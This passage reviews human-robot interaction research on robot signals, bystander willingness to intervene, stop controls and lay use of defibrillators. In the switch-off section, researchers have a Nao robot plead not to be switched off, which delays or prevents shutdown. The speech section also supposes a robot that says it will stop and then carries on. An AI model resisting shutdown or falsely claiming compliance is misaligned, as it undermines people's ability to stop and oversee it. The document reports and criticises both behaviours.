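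Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, devised a way for a robot to show through movement alone that it cannot do a task. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the planner keeps the robot's hand still on the cup and searches for a movement of the elbow, shoulder and base that resembles the one the hand would have made. The robot raises and lowers its elbow, then repeats the movement twice. If a shelf will not move, the robot keeps its hand still and leans its body towards the shelf.

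The obvious alternatives misled people in different ways. When the planner copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down. When it copied how each body part would have moved in a successful push, the robot swung to the left. Copying only how the hand would have moved worked better because the hand defines the task.

In a video-based user study, people identified the task and the cause of failure better when the robot used this method than when it repeated the failed action. They were also more willing to work with it in future. The method covers only tasks in which the hand cannot get any further, and the robot has to recognize that it is stuck, so the method could not have alerted anyone to an undetected problem such as the contact lens in front of the factory vehicle.

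### The turn signal that people misread

Lights can work while a robot is standing still, and car drivers already know some of their meanings. A research group at the University of Texas at Austin therefore expected people to understand turn signals on a robot. In a pilot test with 13 people, some thought the robot would move toward the flashing side, but others took the signal as an instruction about where to go themselves.

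Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, then tested whether people could learn what the signal meant just by seeing it used. A participant and a robot walked towards each other along a corridor 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide. In some trials the robot flashed yellow lights on one side when the person was seven metres away, and it changed lanes at 2.75 metres. At ordinary walking speed, this gave the person about two seconds to interpret the lights. For half the participants, the robot had also changed lanes at the far end of the corridor, while the two were still too far apart to get in each other's way. Nobody pointed out or explained this demonstration.

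The researchers recruited 47 people and excluded seven, three because of software failures and four because they stopped in front of the robot to see what it could do. The remaining 40 made one crossing each, with ten people in each condition. A crossing counted as a conflict if the person and the robot blocked each other or the person had to swerve at the last moment.

| | Conflicts without lights | Conflicts with lights |
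|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Demonstration | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Turn-signal lights alone made almost no difference, although they are among the most familiar signals. Combined with a single demonstration, the lights reduced conflicts from 90 to 20 per cent.

With ten people per condition, the exact figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for two conflicts in ten is about 3 to 56 per cent, although the difference between nine and two is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also made conflicts as likely as they could by having the robot always move to the side that most people choose, at the last possible moment. A robot in a real corridor would cause fewer conflicts even without lights. The demonstration also made the robot's path curvier, which may itself have made people more careful.

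The experiment shows that a signifier that works on one machine may not work on another, because people can tell from the road what a car's indicator refers to, but can't tell this from a corridor. It also shows that a few seconds of watching can replace some instruction. Robots that work all day among the same people could routinely provide such demonstrations, but someone who meets the robot as it comes round a corner would get only the signal.

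Signals people have known since childhood may need less demonstration. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hart et al. displayed an animated head on the robot's screen. The head looked where the robot was about to go, and people interpreted this gaze more easily than the lights.

The position of a light may matter too. LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues compared three light signals and three motion signals on a robot arm that shared a table with a person. A lit bracelet near the robot's hand seemed the most noticeable and least confusing, but the differences were not statistically significant.

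### Asking a stranger for help

Tones reach people who are looking elsewhere, but they are often vague, like the chime in the recalled Fiat Chrysler cars. People who hear a robot beep may not know whether to help it or get out of its way. A spoken sentence can state both the problem and what to do about it.

Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, compared three ways of asking for help in virtual reality. Their 24 participants met a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press the button at a pedestrian crossing or push it free. The robot made each request in one of three ways:

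- a spoken sentence, such as "Please push me out of this spot"
- a sad face on its display
- a game projected on the ground, such as Pac-Man ghosts in the direction the robot needed to go.

Speech was the clearest signal. Nine participants understood from the sad face that something was wrong but not what to do about it, and others thought the robot had a flat battery or a fault. Two people mistook the projections for advertisements.

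Sixteen of the 24 participants described the robot's spoken requests as rude or impolite, even though it said "please". Several felt that it was ordering them around, and one worried that it might hurt people who disobeyed. Participants were more willing to help after the playful request than after the spoken one, especially when they had to push the robot.

The participants refused only seven of the 216 requests. Two refusals followed spoken requests to push, which the participants thought was too much effort. The other five came from people who had not fully understood the face or the game. Speech would be the better choice for a robot blocking a fire exit, where being understood is more important than being liked. The high rate of help is weak evidence of how people would behave on a real street, because the participants had come to take part in a study, had nowhere else to be and were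 pushing a virtual robot that weighed nothing. The same research group later took a robot with a peephole onto a street.

People also seem to prefer speech when a robot explains what has gone wrong. In Huy Quyen Ngo's in-person tests (*Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, 2024), participants preferred spoken explanations to non-verbal ones.

### Speech as a control

A robot that talks seems able to listen. If it can't, its voice is a false affordance, and if it can, people still have to guess which words will work. Nicole Yankelovich, an interface researcher at Sun Microsystems, described this problem in *How Do Users Know What to Say?* (1996). A graphical interface shows its buttons and menus, but the functions of a speech interface are invisible. Yankelovich's remedies included prompts that name the acceptable answers and more detailed prompts for people who fall silent.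 These suit a telephone call, but people are unlikely to wait for a list of options while a robot is swinging its arms at a table.

In a 2016 study, Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 users of voice assistants and still found a wide gap between what people expected of the assistants and what the assistants could do.

Language models can interpret "stop", "hold on" and "leave that alone" without a fixed list of commands, which makes phrasing much easier, but people still have to work out what the system can do. Subramonyam and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning. Before writing a prompt, a person has to judge whether the model can perform the task, how to instruct it and how to recognize a good result. In a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, people without AI expertise who tried to improve a chatbot's instructions tended to treat the chatbot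 like a person receiving directions and to generalize from one or two attempts.

A physical body may raise people's expectations of a machine further. Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) compared a robot with text and voice assistants, all using the same kind of language model, and found that people expected more sophisticated non-verbal behaviour from the robot.

A bystander mainly can't be sure whether a spoken command will affect the robot's movement. A robot's conversation software may have no connection to the software that moves its arms. Such a robot could answer "Of course, I'll stop" and carry on, which would be worse than silence because the person would believe the command had worked. The maker of the X2 added conversation without adding a spoken stop.

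The great advantage of a spoken stop is that a person can use it from across a room with both hands full, and many people would shout "stop" without thinking. But a robot that obeys every shout will halt whenever a parent shouts it at a child nearby, and one that obeys only its operator will ignore a bystander who sees the danger first. Noise, accents and different languages cause further failures. Speech therefore makes more sense as an addition to a physical control than as a replacement.

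### Do driverless vehicles need external displays?

External displays are lights, text or symbols on the outside of a driverless vehicle, meant for people around it. They are proposed because the vehicle has no driver who might nod or wave a pedestrian across.

In 2019, de Clercq and colleagues had 28 people watch approaching cars in virtual reality and hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. When a car was yielding, people felt safe for more of the time if it had a display. Participants had to learn what a smiley or a moving light meant, but they understood the word "WALK" from the start.

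Opponents reply that pedestrians mostly watch the vehicle. AlAdawy and colleagues (2019) found that in typical light, more than 90 per cent of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. Most pedestrians have decided whether to cross before they can see where the driver is looking, so they can't usually be relying on eye contact.

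*Ghost Driver* (2016), a Wizard-of-Oz study, supports this view. In such studies, a hidden person controls a machine that participants take to be autonomous. Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and recorded 67 people who met the apparently empty car at a crossing or a traffic circle. People dealt with the car smoothly without any display, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. A display might have warned them, but they would not have needed a warning if the car had been driven better.

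Displays can also do harm if people trust them more than the vehicle's movement. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested this in a simulator that projected a street around the pedestrian. Sixty participants each faced 50 approaching cars. The display usually lit up only when the car was going to yield, but in two trials it lit up and the car kept going. The first time this happened, 35 per cent of the participants walked into the road.

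Those participants had already seen the display work correctly many times, but Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz found that trust in a display was very high from the outset in a 2019 virtual-reality study of 18 people. Trust fell sharply after false messages but recovered quickly. The demonstration that makes a robot's turn signal useful may therefore also make people more vulnerable when the signal is wrong.

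Nearly all this evidence comes from places where no car could hit anyone. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Allusion Project* (2022) noted that few studies had used an actual roadway. It responded to this weakness by measuring pedestrians' decisions and glances as well as their opinions.

The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Pedestrians can learn most of what they need from a car that brakes early and firmly, so a display adds little and could mislead them. But a car standing at the kerb gives them no motion to interpret, and it may be parked, waiting for a passenger or about to pull out. The case for a display is strongest there, as it was for the hypothetical delivery robot's warning before a restart. Announcing that a vehicle is about to move would also be safer than telling someone to walk, because a car in the next lane might not stop.

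### Telling people how to change what the machine does

Almost all of these signals show what the machine is about to do. The exceptions prompt people to move or to help the machine with its task. None shows a bystander how to stop the machine or redirect it.

Some recent research on motion is closer to this question, although it concerns people who already have a means of control. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) asks how a robot's movement affects the corrections its supervisor gives, not only whether the supervisor can guess its goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot infers the user's goal and helps them reach it. Its movement shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident the inference is. A user who sees the arm heading for the wrong cup can correct it early, whereas a bystander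 might see the same mistake but would have no way to correct it.

Daniel Brooks, Holly Yanco and colleagues focused more directly on untrained people in their work on robot failures, which compared a phone app with lights and buttons on the robot. Unlike a turn signal, the app and the buttons both combine a signal with a control. An app can explain a fault in words, list the available actions and confirm that one has worked, and the person can use it from a safe distance. But a stranger has to know the app exists, install it and connect to the right robot. That may be reasonable when a robot is stuck in a doorway, but not when it is rolling towards a child. A button on the robot needs no phone, but the person has to come within reach of the machine and work out what the button does.

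The wording beside such a button also needs testing. Eisma and colleagues (2021) showed 103 people pictures of cars with different messages and asked whether they would cross. "WALK" and "DON'T WALK", which address the pedestrian, produced faster and more consistent decisions than "BRAKING", which describes the car. "STOP" could describe the car or instruct the pedestrian, and most people took it as an instruction and said they would not cross. The "STOP" on a delivery robot's button is ambiguous in the same way to someone who sees the word before the button. "PRESS TO STOP ROBOT" makes it clear that the person should press the button and that the robot will stop.

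## Experiments on whether people step in

People may understand a label such as "PRESS TO STOP ROBOT" and still not press the button. Experimenters have studied this reluctance by staging robot failures and by pairing people with someone who might act for them. They have also invited people to switch off a robot that begged to stay on, and had an unreliable robot point the way out of a smoky building.

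### The grocery-packing robot

Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, left 64 people, one at a time, with Baxter, a red two-armed industrial robot larger than most adults. The robot packed 11 items into a grocery bag and failed on three of them, in ways the researchers had programmed:

- It needed help. The gripper closed above a small cereal box, then lifted the box and dropped it. The third attempt succeeded only if the person had placed the box in or under the gripper.
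- It damaged the shopping, either by crunching a bag of crisps or by pushing the whole grocery bag off the table.
- It threatened the person, either by throwing a foam potato over their left shoulder or by swinging a box of cereal close to them.

Half the participants had the chance to help before the robot damaged the shopping and threatened them, and 26 of 32 (81.3 per cent) did. The other half had the chance afterwards, and 19 of 32 (59.4 per cent) helped. The threats were convincing enough that 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away.

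The drop in helping is less certain than it appears from the percentages. The researchers used a one-sided test, for a decrease only, and got a p-value of 0.0497, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.10, and with one more helper in the second group, even the one-sided p-value would have been above 0.05.

The experimenter's behavior, as well as the robot's, differed between the two groups. In the second group, the experimenter had already come back twice to lay out more groceries after a failure, so those participants may have learned that somebody else would deal with the problem.

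Half of each group saw a face on the robot's screen. It looked happy when the packing went well, angry when the robot threatened the person, and surprised and then sad when the robot could not pick up the box. In the videos, 24 of the 32 people who saw the face helped, compared with 21 of the 32 who did not, which is not a significant difference. In the questionnaire, all 32 people who had seen the face said they had intervened, compared with 25 of the others. Some were probably counting help they had given at other moments, so the questionnaire makes the face look more useful than the videos do.

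The angry face may even have kept people from recognizing the failure as a fault. One participant thought the robot had dropped the cereal box by accident "since the robot looked sad", but did not think the later failure, when the robot looked angry, was an accident. Thirty-one participants did not believe the failures were accidental, 16 were unsure and 17 fully believed they were. Many thought the failures were part of the experiment.

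People who think a failure is staged have less reason to fear it. They also know that an experimenter is nearby and, as one participant pointed out, that a university has approved the study. This probably made people readier to reach towards the robot than they would be in a shop. But thinking the failure is a test can also hold people back, because they may prefer to watch what happens. One participant who did not treat the robot as wanting help was "curious to observe".

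Seventeen people said the failures had discouraged them from helping, but 11 of them had helped anyway. Asking people whether they would step in is therefore a poor substitute for watching whether they do.

The experiment measured whether people helped with a task, and nobody had a control to stop the robot. To help, people had to put their hands within the robot's reach. For half of them, the robot had just thrown something or swung its arm at them. About 60 per cent of this group helped anyway, which Morales and colleagues found "somewhat alarming" because people have died after entering the workspace of industrial robots. Baxter's arms are safe by design, but most of the participants would not have known that, so some of those who held back may have shown better judgement than those who helped.

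### Leaving it to a partner

The grocery shoppers were alone with the robot, whereas people in a restaurant or on a street can often hope that somebody else will deal with the problem. Diffusion of responsibility means that a person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a crowd, for example, each person may put off calling an ambulance because they assume someone else already has. Psychologists call the resulting inaction the bystander effect.

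Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) turned this situation into a game in *Losing Control in Social Situations*. A balloon on a screen swelled towards a pin, and the player could press a button to stop it. Players lost up to 30 points for pressing, and fewer the longer they waited, but they lost 80 to 99 if the balloon burst. In some trials the player also had a partner, supposedly another person but really a program. If the partner pressed first, the player lost nothing. As in many emergencies, the player did best if someone else acted, but risked a much larger loss if nobody did.

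Players let about ten balloons in 30 burst when they were alone, but only six when they had a partner. Leaving some of the work to the partner was sensible, because the partner sometimes did it.

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) replaced the supposed person with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that participants knew was artificial. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Again, they lost fewer points by waiting, unless they waited too long.

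| | First experiment (123 people) | Second experiment (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people acted when alone | 82% | 83% |
| When Bobby could only watch | not tested | 83% |
| When Bobby could also act | 68% | 66% |

The headline of Dolan's news article about the study, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (2026), goes further than these figures support. Le and colleagues programmed Bobby to act in 30 per cent of trials, once the circle had passed 80 per cent of its full size. If Bobby acted first, the person could no longer act.

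If people had behaved with Bobby exactly as they did alone, the person and Bobby would both have been ready to act in about 25 of every 100 trials in the first experiment (30 per cent of 82). If Bobby was quicker in 14 of those 25, that would explain the whole drop from 82 to 68 per cent without anyone holding back. This is quite possible, since the game rewarded waiting.

Knowing when people pressed would help settle the matter, but Le and colleagues report only how often they pressed. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) report a measure of timing in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*. Their 30 participants played the balloon game with Cozmo, a small robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. When people stopped the balloon themselves, it had reached practically the same size as when they played alone. This comparison leaves out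 the trials in which Cozmo acted first, so it cannot show how much longer people would have waited in those trials.

Ciardo and colleagues' participants did feel less in control with a partner present. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated their control over the result at 6.2 when they stopped the balloon in Cozmo's presence and at 6.5 when they were alone. In a second experiment, participants could either stop the balloon themselves or wait for a faulty air pump to fail, which it sometimes did before the balloon burst. The faulty pump did not lower their sense of control, and they stopped the balloon slightly earlier with it than with a reliable pump.

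Ciardo and colleagues conclude that a partner weakens a person's sense of control only if it seems to have intentions of its own. A University of East Anglia thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, casts some doubt on this. Its participants reported less control with any partner, even one they believed to be a preprogrammed computer.

These games make diffusion of responsibility towards machines plausible, but they do not establish that a robot would make a bystander slower to prevent harm. People who feel less in control may still act, and losing a few points is a weak substitute for an injury. Le and colleagues also found that, although people felt less in control when Bobby could act, they judged the delay between their own action and its result to be shorter, which psychologists often take as a sign of a stronger unconscious sense of having caused the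 result.

If the effect carries over, it matters most when the other party only seems able to act. Suppose a bystander misses one hazard in five when alone, but two in five when a sign says that staff are watching through the robot's cameras. If the staff catch half of what the bystander misses, one hazard in five still gets past both, the same as when no staff are watching. If the staff are busy with another robot, two in five get past.

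### Switching off a robot that objects

Switching off a small, stationary robot carries no risk of injury, so any reluctance to do it must have another cause. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, Hoek and colleagues (2007) asked people to switch off a robot after playing a cooperative game with it. People hesitated about three times as long if the robot had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during the game. The researchers took this hesitation as a measure of how alive the robot seemed.

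Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested a more direct influence, the robot's own objection, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*. In their Wizard-of-Oz study, 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of the dark.

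Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched the robot off after hearing the plea waited an average of 10.0 seconds before trying, while those who heard no plea waited 4.7 seconds. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Some wanted to see what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong.

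This experiment only partly supports the earlier one. If agreeable behaviour makes people hesitate, a chatty robot that told jokes and shared its tastes should have delayed them more than a businesslike one. The delays did not differ significantly when the robots made no plea. When they did plead, people took longer to switch off the businesslike robot (14.4 seconds) than the chatty one (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a previously businesslike robot puzzled people, so some of the delay may have been surprise rather than sympathy.

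Leaving the robot on also did no harm, and the message over the loudspeaker had given participants a choice. People seem to have fewer scruples when experimenters give orders. Horstmann and colleagues describe one study in which every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to, and another in which every participant gave a robot what appeared to be the strongest possible electric shock. So a plea might not delay anyone if the robot were about to hurt a child. But designers have little reason to take the risk, since a robot can do its job without pleading to stay on.

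The most useful result for the design of stop controls was incidental. Before the experiment, the instructor pointed out Nao's button and explained that a single press produced a status report and holding it down switched the robot off. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt, including eight who needed between four and seven. Eleven people needed help from the experimenter. The button had to be held down, like the start button in the Lexus, and many people had trouble with it even though they had heard the instructions within the past hour and were in no danger.

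### Following a robot that had already failed

Sometimes a person can override a machine just by ignoring it. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would ignore a robot during a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

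The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave the way they had come in, through a doorway with exit signs.

All 26 people whose choices the researchers analysed followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. According to Ubergizmo (2016), the study began with 30 people, but the analysis left out two who stayed in the room and two others for unrelated reasons. If the two who stayed are counted, 26 of 28 people followed the robot, or 93 per cent.

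Other volunteers saw more serious failures. Some followed the robot's directions after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. When the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, people began to question it, but most still did not leave the way they had come, and some went where it pointed.

The researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot became an "authority figure". Part of the result has simpler explanations. The experimenters had asked people to follow this robot a few minutes earlier, and it was labelled as a robot for emergencies. The back exit could also have been a reasonable choice in a real fire, since smoke was filling the hallway to the entrance. Morales and colleagues add that it is hard to know whether the volunteers believed the emergency was real. Someone who thought it was a drill could follow the robot without trusting it to keep them safe in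 a real fire.

Other work limits how far the result applies. Georgia Tech notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The volunteers in the original experiment also had no crowd around them, and Nayyar (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, raises the possibility that people would rather follow other people than a robot. Even so, Wagner, one of the original researchers, concluded in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to trust robots too much.

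A milder experiment by Salem and colleagues in 2015 had a similar result. People rated a faulty robot as less reliable but still followed its instructions, especially when they could easily undo any damage. People can evidently lose confidence in a machine and still obey it, so a questionnaire about trust may not predict who will override it.

### Causes of inaction and possible remedies

A bystander who stands still next to a malfunctioning robot may not have noticed the problem, may be afraid, may doubt that they are allowed to touch it, may trust the machine, or may expect someone else to act. These causes produce the same behavior but require different changes to the machine.

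None of these experiments tested whether people notice a problem, because the experimenters put participants in front of it with little else to do. But the grocery experiment shows that people can see everything that happens and still not recognize a fault. A robot that has detected its own failure can announce it. When Morales and colleagues asked how a robot should do this, 29 of the 64 participants suggested a spoken message and 14 a facial expression.

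Fear of injury is often justified, so designers should not try to talk people out of it. They can instead put a stop control where a frightened person can use it, such as on a wall several metres from the robot. One of the grocery shoppers, who was "wary of getting within its arms' reach" and ready to dodge more flying objects, might well have pressed a button on the far side of the room.

Doubt about permission is probably the easiest cause to remove, but these experiments provide little evidence about it because Morales and colleagues told participants beforehand that they were free to help, and Horstmann and colleagues invited theirs to use the switch. Passers-by get no such invitation, but a label reading "ANYONE MAY STOP THIS ROBOT" could give them one. Researchers could test the label by putting it on half of a group of robots, staging the same fault on all of them and telling people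 nothing in advance.

Such a label would do little to help someone who believes the machine knows best. In the smoky hallway, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, so a warning probably has to come at the moment of decision. The evacuation researchers hoped to find ways for a robot to show people how far to trust it, but a robot that is wrong about the exit may also be wrong about its own reliability.

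An interface can also show people whether anyone else can act. Le and colleagues' participants acted just as often when Bobby could only watch as when they were alone. A robot display reading "NO ONE ELSE CAN STOP THIS ROBOT" might therefore keep a bystander from waiting for a remote operator, provided the message is true. To stop the people in a crowd from waiting for one another, the machine would have to single somebody out, for instance by giving spoken instructions to the closest person, much as a defibrillator talks an untrained rescuer through each step.

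## Trials of defibrillators used without training

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable machine that gives an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping. Airports, schools and shopping centres keep AEDs on the wall for whoever is nearest to use. Few automated machines have been tested so often on people who had never used one.

The shock mainly treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of beating. HealthDay's *Public Defibrillators Turn Bystanders into Rescuers* (2002) gives a survival rate of over 90 per cent when treatment starts within a minute and 10 per cent when it starts after ten minutes, about how long medics take to reach a home.

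### What the person does and what the machine does

A rescue with an AED goes roughly like this:

1. The person notices that someone has collapsed, calls the emergency services and fetches the AED.
2. The person opens it and turns it on, and it begins to give spoken instructions.
3. The person bares the patient's chest, peels two sticky pads off their liners and places one on the upper right of the chest and the other on the lower left side. Pictures show the positions.
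4. The machine detects the pads' contact with the skin, warns everyone to stand clear and analyses the heart rhythm.
5. If a shock could help, the machine either gives it or tells the person to press a button. If not, it announces that no shock is needed.
6. The voice tells the person to give chest compressions, and the machine later checks the rhythm again.

An untrained bystander can't read a heart rhythm, so the defibrillator diagnoses it and decides whether to shock. It also removes most of the danger of making a mistake. According to the maker's summary in Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart Home Defibrillator, Model M5068A*, that model has no manual shock option, and its instructions include the line "If in doubt, apply the pads." A user who puts the pads on someone who has only fainted should hear that no shock is needed.

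The rhythm analysis is very accurate. Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System*, which reproduces the US regulator's review of a model approved in 2022, reports that the software recognized 98.9 per cent of recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation and never advised a shock for a normal rhythm. Using an AED needlessly therefore does very little harm, so designers can make it as conspicuous as they like. A needless press of a robot's stop button, by contrast, may block a pavement.

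Following the guidance interrupts chest compressions, because nobody may touch the patient during the analysis. *Effects of automated external defibrillators on hands-off intervals in lay rescuers* (Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues, 2022) cites international guidelines that limit these pauses to ten seconds. Slow, detailed voice instructions may help a beginner place the pads but harm the patient by prolonging the pauses.

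### Pressing a button or letting the machine shock

Semi-automatic AEDs require the person to press a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic ones deliver it themselves. Automatic delivery removes a step at which a frightened person might freeze. But an AED cannot detect whether someone is still touching the patient, whereas a person can check before pressing a button. The Avive, which is fully automatic, addresses this by sounding a warning before the shock and flashing red lights on both sides while nobody should touch the patient.

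Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, compared semi-automatic and automatic defibrillators with 236 medical students in their first week at university. Without instruction, 95.8 per cent of the students delivered a shock to a manikin. They took an average of 77.5 seconds with the semi-automatic model and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one. After 15 minutes of instruction, the times fell to 55 and 59.6 seconds. The automatic model was probably slower because it had to give people time to step back.

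Pressing the button did not slow these students down. They were young, had chosen medicine and knew the patient was a manikin, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether an ordinary passer-by would hesitate to shock a real person. It does suggest that most of the time taken to deliver a shock is spent on other steps.

The Avive also requires the person to select child mode. The machine starts in adult mode, and pressing a "Child" button lowers the shock from 150 to 50 joules. A second press raises it again, so an anxious double press would undo the choice. The hypothetical delivery robot has the same kind of toggle. The Avive's button lights up in child mode, which gives some feedback.

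### Schoolchildren and paramedics

In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry, Comess and colleagues (1999) timed 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics and 15 untrained schoolchildren, aged about 11 or 12, in a simulated cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average from reaching the scene to giving the shock, and the professionals took 67.

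| | Children | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 15 | 22 |
| Average time to shock | 90 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Range | 69 to 111 seconds | 50 to 87 seconds |
| Wrongly placed pads | 0 | 0 |
| Touched the patient during the shock | 0 | 0 |

Some of the children were faster than the slowest professionals. At the survival rates HealthDay gives, a 23-second delay would lower a real patient's chance of survival by about three percentage points, if survival fell evenly with time. Waiting for the ambulance to bring an AED would lower it far more.

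All the children used the same model of AED, so their success shows only that an AED can be easy enough for a child to use without training, not that AEDs in general are.

### Four machines, four sets of mistakes

In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) tested four AED models with 64 adults aged 35 to 55, 16 per model. None had used an AED before or worked in medicine. Each volunteer rushed into a room where a manikin lay on the floor in trousers, a buttoned shirt and a zipped jacket. An AED was on a chair nearby, and the volunteer had five minutes to use it.

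| Model | Both pads on bare skin | Pads wrongly next to each other | Gave a shock | Median time to shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips HeartStart OnSite | 16 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 99 seconds |
| Medtronic CRPlus | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 93 seconds |
| Cardiac Science Powerheart | 9 of 16 | 0 of 13 | 12 of 16 | 132 seconds |
| Zoll AED Plus | 8 of 16 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 16 | 210 seconds |

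The Medtronic model was the fastest to use, but more than half its users put the pads side by side, at the same height or on the same side of the chest. When the pads are very close together, much of the current can pass between them without crossing the heart. Only seven of the 16 Medtronic users got both pads onto skin and properly apart, compared with 15 of the 16 Philips users.

The Powerheart's 12 shocks are also misleading, because three of those users had left the plastic liner on a pad. Small holes in the liner let enough of the pad touch the manikin for the machine to detect a heart rhythm and advise a shock, but a real patient would probably have received far too little current. These users heard the right instruction, pressed the button and had good reason to think the rescue had worked.

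The two perfect scores for giving a shock leave out two Medtronic users and one Philips user because the test manikin could not handle their badly placed pads. They also leave out another Philips user because of a fault in the test equipment. If the badly placed pads count as failures, the corrected scores are 14 of 16 for Medtronic and 14 of 15 for Philips.

The pads caused most of the lost time and mistakes. Two Zoll users and three Powerheart users never got the pad packet open. Five Zoll users stuck the pads onto the manikin's clothes. Five Medtronic users accidentally pulled the pads' plug out of its socket while struggling with the packet. As Bainbridge would have predicted, people had trouble with the part that the designers could not automate.

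Andre and colleagues traced nearly all the trouble to five features:

- The person had to turn the machine on separately, which some Zoll users found difficult.
- The instructions were brief and left steps for the person to infer.
- Parts came loose easily.
- The picture on each pad did not show where the other pad went.
- The voice did not lead the person through placing the pads.

The Philips model had a picture of both pads on each pad, and its voice told people to look at the pictures carefully and copy them exactly. Sensors detected what the person was doing, so the next instruction came when the previous step was complete. With the other three models, the voice often described one step while the person was still busy with another, such as telling them to plug something in or press something while they were still struggling with a plastic bag.

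Philips paid for the trial and employed three of its five authors, one of whom, Dawn Jorgenson, had also worked on the study of schoolchildren. The listed faults look rather like a list of the ways the other models differed from the Philips one. Still, all four groups used the same manikin, and a gap of 16 to 8 in getting the pads onto skin is too large to put down to chance. The company's funding is more a reason to doubt the ranking of the models than to doubt that their design mattered.

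Training would have helped, but only partly. Andre and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17 per cent of older people placed the pads wrongly just after a lesson and 48 per cent did so three months later. People who have forgotten a lesson can still look at a good picture on the pad. In another experiment, doctors put 78 per cent of the lower paddles in the wrong place.

The volunteers also had much less to work out than a real bystander. The experimenters had told them that the victim had no pulse, that somebody had already called for help and that they should use the AED at once. The trial therefore did not test whether people would notice the problem, understand it and decide to act.

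### Real arrests at Chicago's airports

The test at Chicago's three airports included those earlier steps. The city placed AEDs a brisk 60 to 90 seconds' walk apart, and travellers could learn about them from signs, pamphlets and videos in the waiting areas. Caffrey, Willoughby and colleagues (2002) tracked the results over two years.

Twenty-one people had a cardiac arrest not caused by injury, and 18 of them were in ventricular fibrillation. Rescuers revived 11 of the 18, and ten were alive with no brain damage a year later. The other seven died, four in cases where nobody used an AED within five minutes and three despite a rapid shock. In four more emergencies that looked like cardiac arrest, the AED correctly gave no shock.

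Nearly all the people who used the machines were volunteers with no duty to help. The rescuers of six of the 11 revived patients had no training or experience with an AED. Sherry Caffrey, who ran the programme, had planned it with flight attendants in mind and told HealthDay that she had never imagined such rescuers. Her co-author Lance Becker told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that national advice had been that nobody should touch an AED without proper training. That advice may have stopped some people who could have worked the machine from trying.

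News reports tended to leave out that three of the untrained rescuers had medical degrees. A doctor who has never used an AED can still recognize a cardiac arrest and is used to touching patients. That leaves about three successful rescues by people with neither AED training nor a medical degree, which shows that such rescues can happen but is too few to estimate how often they would.

The survival rate of ten in 18 is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 31 to 78 per cent. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is unusually good in an airport, because it is crowded and brightly lit, help is close, and some passengers are likely to be doctors or nurses.

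### The machine that stays on the wall

Elsewhere, most patients never get a shock from a bystander's AED. *Defibrillators may help kids survive cardiac arrest* (American Heart Association News, 2018) reports on 971 cardiac arrests in people aged 18 or under that happened outside hospital in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Somebody used an AED in 10.3 per cent of them, and in only 2.3 per cent of those involving infants.

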